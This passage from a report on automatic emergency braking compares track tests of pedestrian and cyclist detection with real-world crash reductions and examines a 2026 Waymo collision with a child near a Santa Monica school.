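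Three clips are weak evidence of reliability. A system that recognised people in reflective clothing only one time in ten would succeed about three times in 30 encounters. AAA's Accord reacted to the fluorescent clothes in all five daytime runs and in none at night, so a manufacturer could easily record three good clips of a car like that in daylight. The clips also show only that the system recognised people, not that the car braked for them. In its failed run, the Malibu recognised the dummy and still hit it.

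This evidence has little effect on the score. Across the five pedestrian scenes, the appearance, target type and weather layers are each worth about 0.11 of the 60 points for frontal collisions. A manufacturer therefore has almost no reason to lie about these layers and little reason to improve its system for them.

Field data makes sense for testing in bad weather, which a laboratory can't produce on demand. The case for using it to test clothing is much weaker, because IIHS, AAA and Euro NCAP's researchers have all put a jacket on a dummy and repeated a run. Palao and colleagues say the cautious start keeps tests repeatable and the workload manageable, and they expect to extend the approach from 2029. One night run in reflective clothing for each car would add little work and would be a better check than any number of clips chosen by the manufacturer.

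### Whether cars with pedestrian braking hit fewer people

The best evidence on real collisions comes from comparing cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Researchers seldom know how far each car has travelled, so they usually cannot compare collisions per kilometre. Instead, they use induced exposure, which substitutes the number of crashes of a type that the system should not affect for distance.

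In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025) used Swedish police and hospital records from 2012 to 2022 to estimate the effect of pedestrian braking. They compared how many pedestrians the cars hit with how often the cars were struck from behind by another vehicle. Cars with pedestrian braking hit 438 pedestrians and were struck from behind in 1,361 crashes, a ratio of 0.32. Cars without it hit 1,690 pedestrians and were struck from behind in 4,206 crashes, a ratio of 0.40. The ratio was 20% lower for cars with the system, which is its estimated effect.

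The method assumes that braking for pedestrians doesn't make a car more likely to be struck from behind, but sudden braking might. If it raised the number of rear-end crashes by 5%, the true reduction in pedestrian collisions would be 16%, not 20%.

| Source | Crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Pedestrians hit, Sweden | 20% (10 to 30%) |
| Amin and colleagues | Cyclists hit, Sweden | 20% (10 to 31%) |
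| Keall and Newstead | Pedestrians and cyclists hit, Australia and New Zealand | 17% (5 to 27%) |
| PARTS | Frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, United States | 9% |

Keall and Newstead (2026), in *Analysis of real word safety benefits of pedestrian autonomous emergency braking (PAEB)*, also checked cars whose automatic braking reacts only to vehicles. Those cars hit as many pedestrians and cyclists as cars without any automatic braking. This makes it less likely that the apparent benefit of PAEB arises because people who buy well-equipped cars drive more carefully.

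PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers combine their equipment records with police crash reports. Its study covers 98 million vehicles, and its estimate is the lowest of the three. In the same study, PARTS estimated that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes with other vehicles by 52% for cars from model years 2021 to 2023. Those are the crashes the system was first designed to prevent, and the reduction is much larger than for crashes with people. PARTS counted a car as equipped if the system was factory-installed, even if the driver had switched it off.

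Earlier American results were higher. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, analysed police-reported crashes for IIHS and estimated a 27% reduction in risk. IIHS (2022) reported 35% fewer pedestrian-related insurance claims, although it also cited studies of GM and Toyota cars that found statistically insignificant reductions of 14% and 16%. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports 13% fewer property damage claims for cars with automatic braking, but such claims rarely involve injured pedestrians or cyclists.

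### Light, speed and type of road

Amin and colleagues also divided their Swedish data by conditions. The figures in brackets are the 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

| Conditions | Fewer pedestrians hit | Fewer cyclists hit |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 20% (±12) | 20% (±12) |
| Darkness | 17% (±18) | 20% (±25) |
| Rain, fog or snow | 34% (±21) | 25% (±29) |
| Speed limit up to 50 km/h | 20% (±13) | 18% (±15) |
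| Speed limit 60 km/h or more | 20% (±29) | 43% (±28) |
| Intersections | 34% (±16) | 13% (±18) |
| Straight roads | 11% (±14) | 34% (±15) |

Results for darkness conflict. According to Automotive Fleet's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems fail to reduce crashes after dark*, the odds of a pedestrian crash in Cicchino's data were 32% lower in daylight and 33% lower under artificial light, but no lower on unlit roads at night. Keall and Newstead estimate a larger benefit at night than by day. The Swedish figure for darkness is consistent with either result because its margin of error is wide and it combines lit and unlit roads.

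AAA's tests suggest that the disagreement is partly due to the age of the cars studied. The 2019 cars it tested never reacted to a dummy on an unlit track, which matches Cicchino's result for cars of that period, but newer cars did better. Crash studies always lag behind the cars on sale because researchers need data from enough crashes.

The Swedish comparison of road types comes closer than the other results to measuring turning, but it doesn't separate turning cars from those that drove straight across a junction. The difference between 34% at intersections and 11% on straight roads is barely larger than its margin of error, and one such difference could easily arise by chance among so many comparisons in the table. The high figure for cyclists on fast roads is based on only 19 collisions involving equipped cars.

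### Why the effect is smaller than on the track

In AAA's daytime track tests, the Accord and Camry stopped for the dummy in all 20 of their runs. In Sweden, cars equipped with pedestrian braking systems hit only a fifth fewer pedestrians. In the crash data of Petersson and colleagues, at least 52% of car-to-pedestrian crashes were of the kind AAA tested, with the car driving straight ahead and the pedestrian crossing. Preventing all of those crashes would have reduced the total by at least 52%, so a 20% reduction means the systems prevented no more than about two-fifths of them.

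Amin and colleagues offer several explanations. Real crashes may differ from the scenes that engineers designed the systems for, drivers may already be braking or steering, and manufacturers may have made the systems cautious to avoid false alarms. Their data also include cars as old as model year 2012, whose systems were much cruder than today's. The records can't show how much each factor contributes.

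They also found no difference in injury severity. Of the pedestrians treated in hospital, 12% had serious injuries, whether or not the car that hit them had pedestrian braking. For cyclists the figure was 8%, again with or without the system. Amin and colleagues think the systems may either avoid a crash completely or not brake at all. AAA's night runs don't fit this well, because in five of the eight runs that ended in a hit, the car had slowed first.

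The comparison may also hide a benefit. Suppose that 100 collisions would occur without the system, 12 of them serious. The system prevents 20 minor collisions and makes two serious ones minor. Of the remaining 80 collisions, 10 are serious. The share of serious collisions hardly changes, from 12% to 12.5%, although two people avoided serious injury.

These studies compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, so they don't test whether cars with high track scores hit fewer people than cars with low ones. Amin and colleagues cite earlier research linking good Euro NCAP pedestrian protection results, which measure how gently the front of the car strikes a person, to better outcomes on the road. A similar study of braking scores would be the most direct test of whether dummy test results reflect safety on the road.

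### Cyclists at night

The American study *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 159,474 police-reported crashes between one car and one cyclist from 2018 to 2022. In 56% of them, the car and the cyclist were on crossing paths. But 57% of the fatal crashes happened when both were travelling along the same road, and in the reconstructed crashes of this type the car was most often travelling at 65 km/h or more.

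They then tested a 2023 Toyota RAV4 and a 2023 Subaru Forester with a bicycle target. By day, at 40 to 60 km/h, both cars avoided or almost avoided a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. The cars did just as well when approaching a slower cyclist from behind at 50 to 70 km/h, by day and at night with high beams. At night with low beams, they hardly slowed for the cyclist ahead.

The Forester stopped for a crossing pedestrian in all but one of the IIHS night runs. Good night-time braking for a pedestrian therefore doesn't guarantee the same for a cyclist. The two tests also differed in speed and direction, so the target may not be the only cause.

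Euro NCAP has no standard night test with a cyclist, so a car could earn full marks in the standard range and still barely brake in the conditions of many fatal crashes.

Kidd and colleagues estimate that systems that worked well in every crossing and same-road scene could address 28,600 police-reported crashes and 600 fatal ones a year. That is about 90% of the crashes they counted, so the estimate is an upper limit. In the Swedish data, systems from the past decade appear to have prevented about a fifth.

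### A road collision beside a track test

A Waymo driverless car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, according to a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 in the morning, in daylight and on a dry road, the empty car was driving north at 17 mph (27 km/h), below the 25 mph speed limit.

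Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

News reports mostly relied on Waymo's version. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the child came from behind a "double-parked SUV" and that the car had slowed to less than 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. NTSB instead describes a queue at a stop sign, based on video from the school and the car, and gives no impact speed. The speed is therefore Waymo's figure, although it is consistent with the minor injuries.

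The nearest Euro NCAP scene is the hidden child, CPNCO. The farside runner, CPFA, matches in other respects.

| | Santa Monica | CPNCO | CPFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Child aged nine | Child dummy | Adult dummy |
| Comes from | Farside | Nearside | Farside |
| Hidden by | Vehicles queuing in the opposite lane | Two parked cars | Nothing |
| Pedestrian's speed | "Rapid pace" | 5 km/h | 8 km/h |
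| Car's speed | 27 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 10–60 km/h |

The collision combined features that Euro NCAP tests separately. None of its pedestrian scenes has someone hidden on the farside. The girl's speed also made the collision harder to avoid than the standard child scene. In the CPNCO layout, a car at 27 km/h has about 1.0 second to recognise a child walking at 5 km/h, but only about 0.5 seconds if the child runs at 8 km/h, as in one of Euro NCAP's robustness layers.

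If the car braked at 8 m/s² and hit her at 6 mph, Waymo's figures imply that it started braking roughly 3.2 m before the impact, at a TTC of 0.42 seconds. It needed 3.6 m to stop, so it would have stopped just short of her if it had reacted 0.06 seconds earlier. The car hit her near its right headlight, but at constant speed it would have hit her nearer its centre, because braking delayed the impact long enough for a child running at 8 km/h to move about 44 cm further across.

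Under FMVSS 127, the same contact with a dummy would be a failure. The European Union's 2022 regulation for automated vehicles requires only that the car slow by 20 km/h when something hides the pedestrian. According to Waymo's figures, the car slowed by at least 18 km/h, so it would have met the European requirement only if it hit her at about 7 km/h or less.

Five days after the collision, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. This is a broader question than whether the car braked in time. A standard track test can't show whether a car is cautious enough in such a setting, because the laboratory sets the approach speed.

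A 15 mph limit had ended about 12 m before the collision. At 15 mph, with the same TTC when braking began, the car would have slowed to about 2 km/h by the time it reached her. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records contain one earlier contact between a Waymo car and a child. Estimating a risk from these two contacts would require knowing how far the cars have driven among children.
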